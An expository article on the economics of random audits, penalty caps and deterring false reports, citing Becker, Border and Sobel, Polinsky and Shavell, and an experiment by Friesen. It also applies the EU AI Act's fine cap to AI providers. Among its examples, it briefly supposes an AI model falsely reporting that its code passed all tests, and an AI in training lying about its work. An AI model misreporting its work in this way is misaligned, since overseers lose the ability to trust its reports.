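# Random audits, limited penalties and the deterrence of false reports

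## What an audit scheme consists of

An audit scheme is a rule for checking some reports and penalising those whose reports turn out to be false. It serves anyone who depends on information held by others and can verify it, but lacks the resources to verify all of it. The theory comes mostly from economics, where it began in the study of crime and tax evasion and later spread to contracts, insurance and the allocation of benefits.

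The problem arises in different settings. A taxpayer knows his own income, but the tax authority can learn it only by paying for an audit. A policyholder knows what the fire destroyed, but the insurer has to pay an assessor to find out. A factory measures its own emissions and sends the figures to a regulator with too few inspectors to visit every site. An AI model reports that its code passed all the tests, and the engineer who set the task has time to rerun only a few of them. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) adds a case from Kurosawa's story in which the incentives are the same but the auditors are brigands with no right to the money, who demand tribute from a village without knowing how much it owns.

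Audit capacity is limited everywhere, and it can shrink. At the Tax Policy Center's *16th Annual IRS/TPC Joint Research Conference on Tax Administration* (2026), Vishal Baloria of the University of Connecticut showed a statement that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, had lost 25% of its workforce. Tax administrations increasingly audit by post, which costs less than auditing face to face. However, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that face-to-face audits generally improve later compliance, while postal audits sometimes reduce it.

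### The parts of a scheme

Suppose a hundred people each make one report and can either tell the truth or lie. An undetected lie is worth 1 more to the person who tells it than telling the truth. The party that receives the reports can check at most twenty of them.

The *reporter* is the person, firm or AI model that knows the truth and makes the report. The *auditor* receives the report and can check it at a cost. In some papers the auditor pays a price for each audit and can buy as many as it likes, while in others it has a fixed capacity. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyzes both versions, and *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies an auditor who can check at most k of n reporters. In the example k is 20 and n is 100.

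The *audit probability*, p, is the chance that the auditor checks a given report. An auditor who draws the twenty reports by lot sets p at 0.2 for everyone, whatever their reports contain. This is a *report-independent audit*. Many schemes instead tie p to the content, because some reports are not worth faking. Das and colleagues give the example of Supplemental Security Income, a US programme that pays monthly cash only to applicants who, among other requirements, claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. An applicant who declares $5,000 has disqualified himself, so the agency learns nothing useful by checking whether he has the money. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) sorts reports into sure truths, sure lies and suspicious ones, and advises the auditor never to check a sure truth.

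The *gain from lying*, g, is how much more the reporter gets from an uncaught false report than from telling the truth. The *penalty*, L, is what a caught liar loses beyond the gain itself. A benefit claimant who only has to repay what he took therefore suffers no penalty (L = 0), since he ends up with what he would have had by telling the truth. The *penalty cap* is the largest L the auditor can impose.

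A *rebate* is a payment or refund to a reporter whom an audit finds truthful. The example does not yet include one. *Commitment* is the auditor's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit rule and carry it out. It matters because the reporter decides before any audit takes place, based on the p he expects, so an announcement he does not believe has no effect on him.

### The deterrence condition

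Count the reporter's payoff from the truth as zero. If he lies, the report escapes the audit with probability 1 − p and he gets g; with probability p the auditor checks it, finds the lie, and he loses L. Truth is at least as good as a lie when

(1 − p)g − pL ≤ 0,

g ≤ p(g + L),

p ≥ g/(g + L).

With g = 1 the last line gives these numbers:

| Penalty L | Lowest audit probability that deters | Audits per 100 reports |
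|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 50 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 20 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 10 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 1 |

An auditor with twenty checks thus needs a penalty of at least 4. More generally, an auditor limited to a given p needs a penalty L of at least g(1 − p)/p. The reasoning goes back to Becker (1968). *Crime and Punishment* assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. The bottom rows of the table also show the basic idea behind Becker's argument for high penalties.

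The *expected penalty* is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, pL. If an audit also takes away the gain from a lie, the expected penalty has to outweigh only the gain that the liar can expect to keep, (1 − p)g. Requiring pL to exceed g is an easy mistake, and would be right only if a caught liar kept his gain. With g = 1 and L = 4, the mistaken rule calls for twenty-five audits per hundred reports and the correct one for twenty.

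Published fines need the same care, because statutes often state a single sum that includes repayment. Das and colleagues write the penalty as a total deduction, which equals g + L in the notation used here, so p must be at least g divided by that total. They cite two real penalty schedules. China's export control authority fines an unlicensed exporter between five and ten times the illicit turnover. If the exporter counts the whole turnover as his gain, checking one export in five deters him at the lower fine, and checking one in ten deters him at the higher fine. Virginia makes a driver who evades a toll pay the toll and an administrative fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the full fee, the threshold is 5/105, or a little under 5%.

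The three-line derivation makes the simplifying assumptions that the audit is free of error and harmless to an honest reporter, and that the reporter is risk-neutral, meaning he values a gamble at its average payoff. Border and Sobel also assume perfect audits and risk neutrality, and describe risk neutrality as a particularly strong assumption.

At exactly p = g/(g + L), the reporter is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and most authors assume he tells the truth. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent reporters do whatever hurts the auditor most. In one of their examples, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An applicant of the first kind who claims 2 stands to gain 1, and an audit that catches him deducts 4, so the threshold is one audit in four. Just above that rate, every claim is truthful and the auditor's payoff is almost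 1.875 per applicant. At exactly one in four, the payoff falls to 0.25 if all the indifferent applicants lie. An auditor who stops at the threshold therefore risks a large loss to save a few audits.

### Schemes in which nobody gains by lying

A scheme is *incentive-compatible* if no reporter does better by lying. When reporters differ in income, losses or entitlements, this requires many inequalities, because in each true state the truth must leave the reporter at least as well off as every false report available in that state. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) applies this condition to a firm that owes money to an outside investor and alone knows its own earnings. Whenever the contract provides for no check, the firm will pay the smallest sum the contract allows, so the payment without a check must be a fixed amount whatever the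 firm has earned, as on a bond.

According to the *revelation principle*, a designer who can set all the terms of an audit scheme loses nothing by considering only schemes that make the truth the best report. A scheme that expects some lying and allows for it can do no better. Suppose a tax office charges 30% of declared income and knows that, under its present rules, every taxpayer declares a tenth less than he earns. The office can instead ask for true incomes and treat each return exactly as it used to treat a return that was a tenth lower. Everyone still pays 27% of what he earns and faces the same chance of an audit. Nobody has a new reason to lie, because a taxpayer who understates his income under the new rules gets what he would have got by understating it further under the old ones, an option he had already turned down. The same substitution works on any scheme, however elaborate.

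The argument has to be changed slightly for auditing. In the textbook setting, every reporter can send every message. But when a report obliges the reporter to pay money, a poor man cannot claim to be rich, because he could not pay what a rich man would owe. The lies a reporter can tell therefore depend on his true wealth, so Border and Sobel proved the principle again for their model.

The principle depends on the designer being free to change the payments. Das and colleagues fix the payments and penalties in advance and let the auditor choose only the audit probabilities. In their model, the auditor's best policy may allow some lying. Applicants entitled to little then overstate their claims, while those entitled to more tell the truth. The auditor accepts the loss because stopping the remaining lies would cost more in audits than it would save.

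When a scheme makes truth the best report for everyone, its audits find no lies. Border and Sobel point out that the auditor already knows what an audit will reveal. In the example, with a penalty slightly above 4 and the same twenty audits, all hundred reports are truthful, and the auditor spends its whole budget confirming twenty of them. If the penalty is cut to 3, a lie gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, so everyone lies and the twenty audits catch twenty liars. A supervisor who judged the two schemes by the number of lies they uncovered would wrongly choose the one with the lower penalty. Deterrence requires auditing honest people, and an auditor who skips those audits once the reports are in has withdrawn the threat that made the reports honest.

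Actual audit programmes fall short of this. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025) estimate that each dollar spent on auditing US tax returns for 2010–2014 initially raised $2.17 on average. The audits could not have raised this money if every audited return had stated the tax correctly. Some of it came from honest mistakes, which no penalty for lying would prevent.

### Why the penalty has a ceiling

If L could be as large as the auditor liked, a few audits would be enough to keep any number of reporters honest. Several things limit L. The most obvious is that a reporter cannot pay more than he owns, and Border and Sobel built their model on this limit. In *Tight Samurai Accountant*, Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) restate that model as one in which an auditor who finds that the reporter held something back seizes everything he has and can do no more.

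The law also limits the penalty, often to well below the reporter's wealth. Border and Sobel note that courts would stop a manager from torturing his subordinates, and that the Eighth Amendment to the US constitution forbids the government to torture tax evaders. More commonly, a statute sets a maximum, such as Virginia's $100.

Often the auditor cannot impose fines and can only withhold a benefit. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies the award of a prize to one of several claimants. When the prize is a job, the employer learns the truth about the person hired and can respond to a disappointment by firing him or denying him a promotion. Such a sanction hurts least those who have least to lose. Let the full benefit be worth 1, its complete loss 0, and an honest report h, between 0 and 1. An undetected lie gains 1 −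 h and a detected one loses h, so deterrence requires an audit probability p ≥ 1 − h. Deterring a lie therefore requires auditing at least one report in five if an honest report would earn 0.8, but at least four in five if it would earn 0.2. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model in training, because its reward for a detected lie cannot fall below the bottom of the scale.

In the extreme case, an auditor can only undo a lie. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) considers a group that decides on the basis of its members' reports, where a member caught lying gets the outcome that the truth would have produced. Here L is zero, so according to the table, every lie that could benefit the liar must be audited. Checking each member whose report decides the outcome is enough if audits never err. It is not enough if an audit can miss a lie, because a false report will then sometimes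 succeed and can never leave its author worse off.

Rewards for honesty are also limited. Border and Sobel observe that a promise to pay arbitrarily large sums must at some point become hard to believe, and Kattwinkel and Preusser cap the refund at what the reporter has paid in plus the auditor's own funds.

In the running example, capping the penalty at 1 raises the required number of audits to fifty, but the auditor can do only twenty. If it spreads them evenly, a lie gains a reporter 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so all hundred reporters lie and the audits catch only twenty of them. The auditor would stop more lies by announcing that it will check twenty reports from a marked group of thirty-nine and none from outside it. Each reporter in the group then has a slightly more than even chance of being audited and tells the truth, while the auditor gives up on deterring the other sixty-one.

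### The main works in order

Zilberman, in *Audits or Distortions*, traces the theory of tax enforcement from Becker's 1968 article to Allingham and Sandmo, who applied it to tax evasion in 1972. Townsend's 1979 paper on costly verification inspired Reinganum and Wilde's work on tax audits in 1985. Border and Sobel published their model in 1987, and Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, considered reporters who dislike risk. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk studied limited penalties in 2017, Brzustowski and Erlanson studied limited audit capacity in 2024, and in 2026 Das and colleagues studied the reporters' choice of the worst equilibrium.

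## Setting the audit rate and the penalty together

An auditor can deter the same lie with many audits and a small penalty or with few audits and a large one. Bentham and other eighteenth-century writers discussed how severe punishments should be. According to *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), Becker was the first to state the problem in formal economic terms, and he also treated the chance of detection as something the state can choose.

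### Why a high fine saves money

Becker adds up what offences cost society. Write O for the number of offences, p for the chance of conviction and f for the punishment, expressed in money. The total loss is

D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

D is the harm that offences do, less what the offenders gain from them. C is the cost of police and courts, which grows with p. In the last term, pO offenders each suffer a punishment worth f, and b converts the offender's loss into a loss for society. For a fine, b is about zero, because other people receive what the offender pays. For imprisonment, b is above 1, because the public pays for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner suffers.

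Detection has no such offset. Becker cites public spending of more than $3 billion on US police and courts in 1965, and about $2,000 per person arrested for a major felony. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives an example closer to auditing. In fiscal 1966 the Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants to see whether they labelled furs and textiles truthfully, and settled 213 cases. This cost $1,272,000, or about $100 per inspection, plus overhead.

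If fines cost almost nothing to impose but detection is expensive, the state should rely on fines as far as it can. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, give a short proof for risk-neutral offenders. Suppose the best fine f were smaller than the offender's wealth y, and let the expected fine be k = pf, where p is the probability of detection. The state could then raise the fine to y and lower the probability to k/y. The expected fine would still be k, so the same people would offend, but catching them would cost less. A fine below the offender's wealth therefore cannot be the best one.

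Suppose 1,000 reporters own $10,000 each, and each audit costs the auditor $100. If the auditor checks half the reports and the fine is $2,000, the expected fine for a false report is $1,000 and the audits cost $50,000. Raising the fine to $10,000 and auditing a tenth of the reports keeps the expected fine at $1,000 and reduces the cost of the audits to $10,000.

Becker did not limit the fine to what the offender owns. If offenders are risk-neutral, his argument therefore implies that the probability of conviction should be as close to zero as possible, with the fine raised to match. He thought this might explain why punishments in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England were severe and convictions rare. More policemen and judges visibly cost money, whereas harsher sentences for the few offenders who came to court had no obvious cost, so governments were under steady pressure to spend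 less on the police.

Once the fine has reached its ceiling, an auditor can add a different kind of penalty. Polinsky and Shavell show that the state should use the whole fine before any imprisonment, because replacing some prison time with an equally deterrent increase in the fine saves the cost of prison. The same order applies to other sanctions that are costly to impose. If an auditor that can check twenty of every hundred reports needs a penalty of 4 but can fine a liar only 3, it might make up the difference by suspending his licence, but it should impose the full fine first.

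### How much lying to tolerate

The argument so far fixes the penalty but not the audit rate. That depends on how many lies the auditor wants to stop, since reporters do not all gain the same amount. Polinsky and Shavell mention a taxpayer whose gain from a false return depends on whether he needs the money for medical care. They let H(g) be the share of people whose gain is at most g, e the harm from one offence, and c(p) the cost of catching offenders with probability p. With the fine at its maximum y, the best probability satisfies

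(e − py) × dH(py)/dp = c′(p).

The right-hand side is the cost of raising the probability slightly. The left-hand side is the number of people this deters, multiplied by the net harm each would have done, which is the harm minus his own gain. Since extra detection always costs something, the best expected fine, py, must be smaller than the harm, e, so some people offend although they do more harm than they gain.

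Suppose each lie does $1,000 of harm, each reporter can be fined up to $5,000, and gains from lying are spread evenly between zero and $2,000. Each audit costs $500. An audit rate of 20% makes the expected fine equal to the harm, but the formula gives 16%. At 16%, reporters who would gain between $800 and $1,000 also lie. Averaged over all reporters, these extra lies cost society a net $10 per reporter, while the auditor saves $20 per reporter on audits.

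This calculation counts a liar's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler objected to Becker's doing the same, and asked what evidence there was that society valued the pleasure of committing murder or arson. If the auditor in the example counts only the harm and the cost of auditing, the best audit rate rises from 16% to 40%, at which nobody lies. The auditor therefore has to decide whose gains count before it can choose the best rate. For most false reports, leaving out the liar's gain seems more natural, because few people would regard the proceeds of a fraudulent claim as a social benefit.

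### Whether a caught liar keeps his gain

In Becker's formula for an offender's expected utility, the income from the offence appears whether or not the police catch him. A caught offender pays a fine but keeps what he took. If F is the fine and he is risk-neutral, deterrence then requires

pF ≥ g.

The deterrence condition introduced earlier assumes instead that an audit also takes back the gain. An auditor who wrongly believes that the liar keeps his gain audits more than necessary. Wrongly assuming that the audit takes back the gain leaves lying profitable. For example, with a gain of 1, a fine of 4 and one audit in five, a liar who keeps his gain still makes 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average.

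The same distinction affects how much an auditor can take from a liar with limited wealth. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell assume that the gain is not available to pay the fine, as when someone takes food from a cabin in the wilderness and eats it before anyone catches him. A reporter who owns 4 and still has the 1 he falsely claimed can lose 5, so an audit rate of 20% deters him. If he will have spent the 1 before the audit, he can lose only 4, and the rate has to be 25%.

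Often an audit recovers part of the gain. If the liar loses a share s of it on discovery, as well as the penalty L, the condition becomes

p ≥ g/(sg + L).

With s = 1 this is the usual deterrence condition, and with s = 0 it is Becker's version.

### What a cap costs in audits

An auditor that cannot raise the penalty must audit more reports to strengthen deterrence. The table shows how many audits it needs for 1,000 reports, rounded up, when the largest possible penalty is a given multiple of the gain.

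| Penalty cap divided by gain (L/g) | Audit probability if the liar loses his gain | Audits per 1,000 | Audit probability if the liar keeps his gain | Audits per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | No probability is enough | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.25 | 250 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.111 | 112 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.0101 | 11 |

Recovering the gain reduces the number of audits most when the cap on the penalty is low. It halves the number of audits if the cap equals the gain, but saves only one audit in a hundred if the cap is 99 times the gain.

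Most of the savings also come from the first increases in the penalty. When a caught liar loses his gain, raising the cap from zero to four times the gain frees 800 of the 1,000 audits, while raising it from nine times to ninety-nine times frees only another 90. A small increase in the penalty lowers the required audit probability by g/(g + L)² per unit of increase. When g is 1, that is a quarter if L is 1 but only a hundredth if L is 9. Becker's argument is therefore strongest when penalties are very low. If the penalty is already nine times the gain, raising it further saves few audits, so even a modest objection to a higher penalty can be enough reason to stop there.

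A penalty cap set as a fixed sum also limits deterrence more as the stakes grow. With a cap of 4, deterring a lie worth 1 requires an audit rate of 20%, a lie worth 4 requires 50%, and a lie worth 16 requires 80%. An auditor who underestimates the stakes and plans for lies worth 1 will deter only the reporters with the least to gain.

### A legal cap for providers of AI models

Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets a cap of this kind for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their products. The European Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap applies to false reports as well as to other breaches, because the Commission may fine a provider for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

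Suppose a provider has a turnover of €10 billion and faces a maximum fine of €300 million. A truthful answer about the safety of a new model would delay its launch, so a false one would be worth €1 billion to the provider. If the provider loses the whole gain when it is caught, the probability of detection must be at least 1,000/1,300, or about 77%, to deter the false answer. If it keeps the gain, even certain detection is not enough, because it would pay €300 million and gain €1 billion.

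Discovery would probably destroy some of the gain but not all of it. The Act allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which would cut off later sales but would not by itself take back revenue already earned. By the last formula, with g at €1 billion and L at €300 million, discovery has to destroy at least 70% of the gain for any audit rate to deter the lie. If it destroys 80%, the Commission has to catch the lie with a probability of about 91%.

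Even these figures assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, but it must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. A fine of half the maximum would raise the required probability from 77% to 87%. Consequences outside the Act can also raise or lower this probability. If customers left a provider caught lying, costing it a further €700 million, the total penalty would be €1 billion and the required probability 50%.

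The cap matters less for smaller lies. If discovery wipes out the gain, a detection probability of 20% deters this provider from any lie worth up to €75 million, and a probability of 50% from any lie worth up to €300 million. Smaller firms also face a larger maximum fine relative to their turnover, because €15 million is the higher of the two limits for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. A 40% chance of discovery would be enough to deter a firm with a turnover of €100 million from a lie worth €10 million, the same proportion of turnover as in the first example.

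There is a theoretical case for making the cap rise with turnover. Polinsky and Shavell compare a poorer and a richer group when the state catches both with the same probability. The best fine for the poorer group is everything they own, and it still deters them too little. The richer group should pay more, because a higher fine deters them better without any extra detection. Their fine should rise only until it deters them enough, which may be less than everything they own.

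### Reporters who dislike risk

The proof that the fine should be as large as possible assumes that offenders are risk-neutral. Most people would rather pay a small sum for certain than face a small chance of ruin, even if the average loss is the same. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, used this risk aversion to argue against combining a huge fine with a tiny probability of detection.

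Polinsky and Shavell (1984) conclude that risk aversion generally calls for lower sanctions and a higher probability of detection. Becker had concluded the opposite, because halving the probability and doubling the fine keeps the average loss the same but makes the gamble riskier. People who dislike risk will then offend less, so the state saves on detection and has fewer offences as well.

For example, suppose a reporter owns 100 and values wealth at its square root, so each additional unit is worth less to him than the last. If he tells the truth, he keeps 100, which he values at 10. If he lies successfully, he gains 21 and has 121, which he values at 11. If an audit takes back the gain and imposes a penalty of 75, he has 25, which he values at 5. He is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the audit probability p satisfies 11(1 − p) + 5p = 10, which gives p = 1/6, or about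 17%. A risk-neutral reporter would be indifferent at 21/96, or about 22%. The last column of the table shows how much another reporter, who stands to gain 44 and lies in every case, would give up to receive the gamble's average outcome for certain. He has the same wealth and the same dislike of risk as the first reporter.

| Penalty | Audit rate that deters a risk-neutral reporter | Audit rate that deters the risk-averse reporter | Cost of risk to the reporter who lies anyway |
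|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 37% | 33% | 3.6 |
| 75 | 22% | 17% | 6.8 |
| 99 | 18% | 10% | 10.9 |

The middle columns support Becker, since dislike of risk lowers the number of audits, especially where the penalty is large. The last column supports Polinsky and Shavell, since the risk costs the undeterred reporter 10.9, which nobody receives. Becker's formula omits this loss because it treats a fine of any size as a transfer.

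Whether the objection matters therefore depends on who faces the gamble. If every reporter tells the truth and audits never err, nobody pays the penalty, and the last column is irrelevant. The 1979 argument was meant for activities that some people should engage in, such as breaking a contract that would cost more to perform than it is worth. An auditor that wants no false reports at all, and can afford to prevent them, has less reason to worry about the objection. It matters more if the auditor leaves some liars undeterred to save money, or penalises honest mistakes as lies.

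Offenders may also like risk. Becker cites work by Smigel and Ehrlich on seven felonies in the United States, which usually found that offences responded more strongly to the probability of punishment than to its severity. In his model, this means offenders prefer risk. Halving the probability and doubling the punishment would then make offending more attractive, so the best policy is a moderate probability with a moderate punishment. The advice to set the largest possible fine therefore depends on how people respond to probability and severity, which experimenters have since tested directly.

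### Small lies and large ones

A reporter can usually choose how big a lie to tell. Stigler pointed out that if a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to commit the smaller offence rather than the larger one *marginal deterrence*, and a maximum penalty for every offence removes it.

Stigler's remedy is to make the expected penalty rise at least as fast as the expected gain. In a scheme that recovers the gain and audits every report with the same probability p, each additional unit of gain has to add at least (1 − p)/p to the penalty. At an audit rate of 20%, a penalty of four times the gain therefore removes the expected profit from lies of every size. The Chinese fines on unlicensed exports, at five to ten times the illicit turnover, would do the same. The cap in Article 101 depends on the provider's turnover and not on the size of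 the lie, so a provider whose lie already warrants the maximum fine pays no more for a bigger one.

If an auditor can deter the largest lie, it does not need marginal deterrence, because an audit rate and penalty that deter a lie worth 10 also deter a lie worth 1. Marginal deterrence matters when the largest lies remain profitable. Suppose the auditor checks 20% of reports, the penalty is capped at 4, and a reporter can tell a lie worth 1 or a lie worth 1.5. If both lies carry the maximum penalty, the smaller yields 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 on average and the larger yields 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so he tells the larger one. If the auditor cuts the penalty for the smaller lie to 1, that lie yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and he switches to it.

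Some reporters have an opportunity to tell only the smaller lie, and the lower penalty leads them to tell it when they would otherwise have told the truth. Lowering the penalty is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more harm from larger lies than it causes from smaller ones. The auditor could also keep both penalties at 4 and raise the audit rate to 1.5/5.5, or about 27%, at which neither lie is worth telling. Graduated penalties are thus mainly useful to an auditor who cannot raise the penalty or afford more audits.

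The best penalty also depends on whether the auditor can look for large lies separately. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1991) compares enforcement aimed at one kind of act with enforcement that catches many kinds at once, as a policeman on the beat does. If all enforcement is specific, extreme sanctions are best for every act under a wide range of assumptions. If it is all general, sanctions should be low for the least harmful acts, rise with the harm, and be extreme only for the most harmful acts.

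An audit of a whole tax return is general, because it can turn up a small undeclared fee as well as a hidden company. An audit of one type of claim is specific. In the example, an auditor who can tell from a report which of the two lies it might contain could check 20% of the reports that may hide the smaller lie and 27% of those that may hide the larger one, and set the maximum penalty for both. An auditor who can't tell which lie a report might contain can't vary the audit rate in this way, so graduated penalties are more useful.

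In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) study a case between the two, in which the authority monitors all acts at the same rate but can vary how often it prosecutes and how severely it punishes. They find that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. For more harmful acts, whether the penalty should rise more slowly than the harm depends on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. Applied to audits, the result for very minor acts suggests that the auditor should correct a false figure without imposing a penalty when the harm is below some threshold.

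### Audits that make mistakes

Real audits miss some lies and accuse some honest people. Let d be the chance that an audit exposes a false report, and a the chance that it wrongly finds a truthful report to be false. Assume that a reporter who is wrongly accused pays the same penalty L as a liar. A liar can then expect

g − pd(g + L),

and a truthful reporter can expect −paL. Truth is at least as good as a lie when

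−paL ≥ g − pd(g + L),

p ≥ g/[d(g + L) − aL].

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 4 and perfect audits, the required audit probability is 0.20. If audits catch 80% of lies and falsely accuse 5% of truthful reporters, it rises to 1/(4 − 0.2), or about 0.263. Missed lies alone would raise it to 0.25, and false accusations account for the rest because they reduce what a reporter gains by being honest. Stigler made the same point when he wrote that convicting innocent people encourages crime.

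The formula also gives a minimum standard for the audit. If d is no larger than a, the audit accuses truthful reporters at least as often as liars, and no penalty can deter lying unless the audit catches every lie. If d is larger than a, deterring lies requires a penalty of at least g(1 − d)/(d − a), even if the auditor checks every report. With the error rates above, this minimum is about 0.27, so an auditor that can only take back the gain cannot deter lying at any audit rate.

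An auditor could compensate for errors by raising the penalty, and would then need fewer audits. The table shows how this affects 1,000 truthful reporters when d = 0.8 and a = 0.05.

| Penalty | Audits | Truthful reporters wrongly penalised | Loss to each of them | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 645 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 4 | 263 | 13 | 4 | 53 |
| 9 | 132 | 6.6 | 9 | 60 |
| 99 | 13 | 0.67 | 99 | 66 |

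The total loss to honest people grows slowly once the penalty reaches 4, and it never exceeds 67. Higher penalties concentrate that loss on fewer people. With a penalty of 4, 13 people in 1,000 lose four times what a lie would have gained them, while with a penalty of 99, about one in 1,500 loses 99 times that amount. Risk-neutral reporters would see little difference between the last two rows, but people who dislike risk would see one. Risk aversion was a weak objection earlier because honest people never faced the gamble, but here they face it whatever they report.

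Errors can also change what honest people do. Block and Sidak, in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, reject combining enormous penalties for price fixing with a minimal chance of enforcement, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake competitive or efficient conduct for collusion. Rasmusen (1995) counts the lost efficient behaviour among the harms of false conviction, along with the suffering of the people convicted and the risk borne by those who fear it. In a benefit scheme, the equivalent loss occurs when someone entitled to a payment does not apply. With a penalty of 4 and the error rates above, an honest claim carries an expected loss of about 0.05, so it is not worth making if the payment is smaller than that. A claimant who dislikes risk would forgo some larger payments too.

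A very large penalty may also make a conviction harder to obtain. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is severe, and conceded that the best fine could then be a limited one. Suppose that audits are perfect and a tribunal upholds every finding when the penalty is 4, but only half of them when it is 9. The required audit rate is 1/5 with the smaller penalty and 1/(0.5 × 10), which is also 1/5, with the larger one, so more than doubling the penalty saves no audits. A larger penalty also gives liars more reason to spend money on hiding the evidence, which lowers d further.

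Defenders of large penalties usually argue that the remedy for errors is better audits rather than smaller fines. Rasmusen's model supports part of this argument, since greater care by the court is worth more when the penalty is larger. But care costs money, and an auditor that needs it to justify a large penalty has to weigh that cost against the savings from doing fewer audits.

Suppose a second auditor rechecks every report that the first finds false, and the reporter is penalised only if both find it false. If the auditors' errors are independent, together they catch 64% of the lies they examine and wrongly penalise 0.25% of the truthful reporters they examine. With a penalty of 4, the required audit rate rises from 26.3% to 31.3%. For 1,000 truthful reports, there are about 313 first checks and 16 second checks, 66 more in total than with one auditor. The number of people wrongly penalised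 falls from thirteen to fewer than one, and anyone wrongly penalised loses 4 instead of 99. The improvement is smaller if the second auditor tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

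## Whether people respond more to the chance or to the size of a penalty

Becker's reasoning implies that a 50% chance of a $1,000 fine deters a risk-neutral person as well as a 5% chance of a $10,000 fine, though the second requires only a tenth as many audits. To test whether people respond to the two equally, an experimenter has to raise the probability, lower the penalty to keep the expected penalty the same, and see whether more or fewer people lie.

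Most studies of deterrence raise the probability of a penalty and leave its size alone, so the expected penalty rises as well. In Olken's 2007 experiment on Indonesian village road projects, for example, the chance of an audit rose from about 4% to 100%. If lying falls in such a study, audits deter it, but a larger fine might have done the same for less money. An auditor can use these studies to learn whether extra audits work, but needs a study that holds the expected penalty fixed to choose between more audits and higher fines.

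### What the theories predict

Comparing the effects of chance and size requires holding the liar's average loss fixed. If p is the chance of an audit, g the gain from lying and L the penalty, that loss is pL when a caught liar keeps his gain and p(g + L) when the audit takes it back. If audits take back a gain of 1, doubling the audit rate from 20% to 40% and halving the penalty from 4 to 2 raises the average loss from 1 to 1.2. An experimenter who made this change would wrongly credit the extra honesty to the higher probability instead of the larger average loss.

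If audits become more frequent and penalties smaller while the average loss from lying stays the same, a risk-neutral reporter should be as willing to lie as before, a risk-averse one more willing, and a risk-seeking one less willing.

People may also neglect small probabilities. Suppose a reporter treats any chance below 2% as zero. An audit rate of 10% with a penalty of 9 may deter him, but at a rate of 1% he lies whatever the penalty. An auditor who kept cutting audits and raising fines would see no harm until the rate fell below 2%, when all such reporters would start lying. If people instead exaggerate small chances, as buyers of lottery tickets seem to, rare penalties deter more than they would if people weighed the chances accurately.

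### Students who could pay to comply

Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, tested this on 139 students at the University of Queensland. In each of 30 rounds, students received a profit and chose whether to pay to comply with a regulation. Those who did not pay faced a stated chance of inspection and a stated fine. A caught violator paid the fine but still saved the cost of compliance, so the relevant quantity was the expected fine. One randomly drawn round counted towards each student's earnings, which averaged AU$30 for the session.

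Before these rounds, the students made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. By this measure, 83% of them disliked risk, 13% were neutral and 4% liked it. The table gives the results for rounds in which compliance cost $5 and the outcome of a violation was uncertain.

| Expected fine | Chance of inspection | Fine | Students who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 10% | $20 | 21% |
| $2 | 20% | $10 | 19% |
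| $4 | 20% | $20 | 33% |
| $4 | 40% | $10 | 49% |
| $4 | 60% | $6.67 | 17% |
| $4 | 80% | $5 | 17% |
| $6 | 30% | $20 | 79% |
| $6 | 60% | $10 | 81% |
| $6 | 80% | $7.50 | 68% |

In the rows with a $20 fine, only the chance of inspection varies. As it rises from 10% to 30%, compliance rises from 21% to 79%. This is strong evidence that inspections deter, but the expected fine also triples.

Becker's equivalence concerns rows with the same expected fine. When the expected fine is $4, compliance first rises as inspections become more likely and fines smaller, then drops to 17%. Friesen made ten such comparisons across all rounds in which the expected fine was less than the cost of compliance. Compliance fell significantly in six, did not clearly change in two, and rose in two, though only one of the rises was statistically significant. In a regression on the same rounds, each extra percentage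 point in the probability of inspection, with the fine cut to keep the expected fine constant, lowered the chance of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point on average. Friesen's 2012 journal article also concludes that increasing the severity of a penalty deters more than an equivalent increase in its probability.

Risk aversion fits this result, and students who had chosen more of the safe lotteries also complied more often. But some of the effect has a simpler cause. Complying costs $5, so a student who faces an 80% chance of a $5 fine can never lose more by violating than by complying, and has a 20% chance of losing nothing. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore violate.

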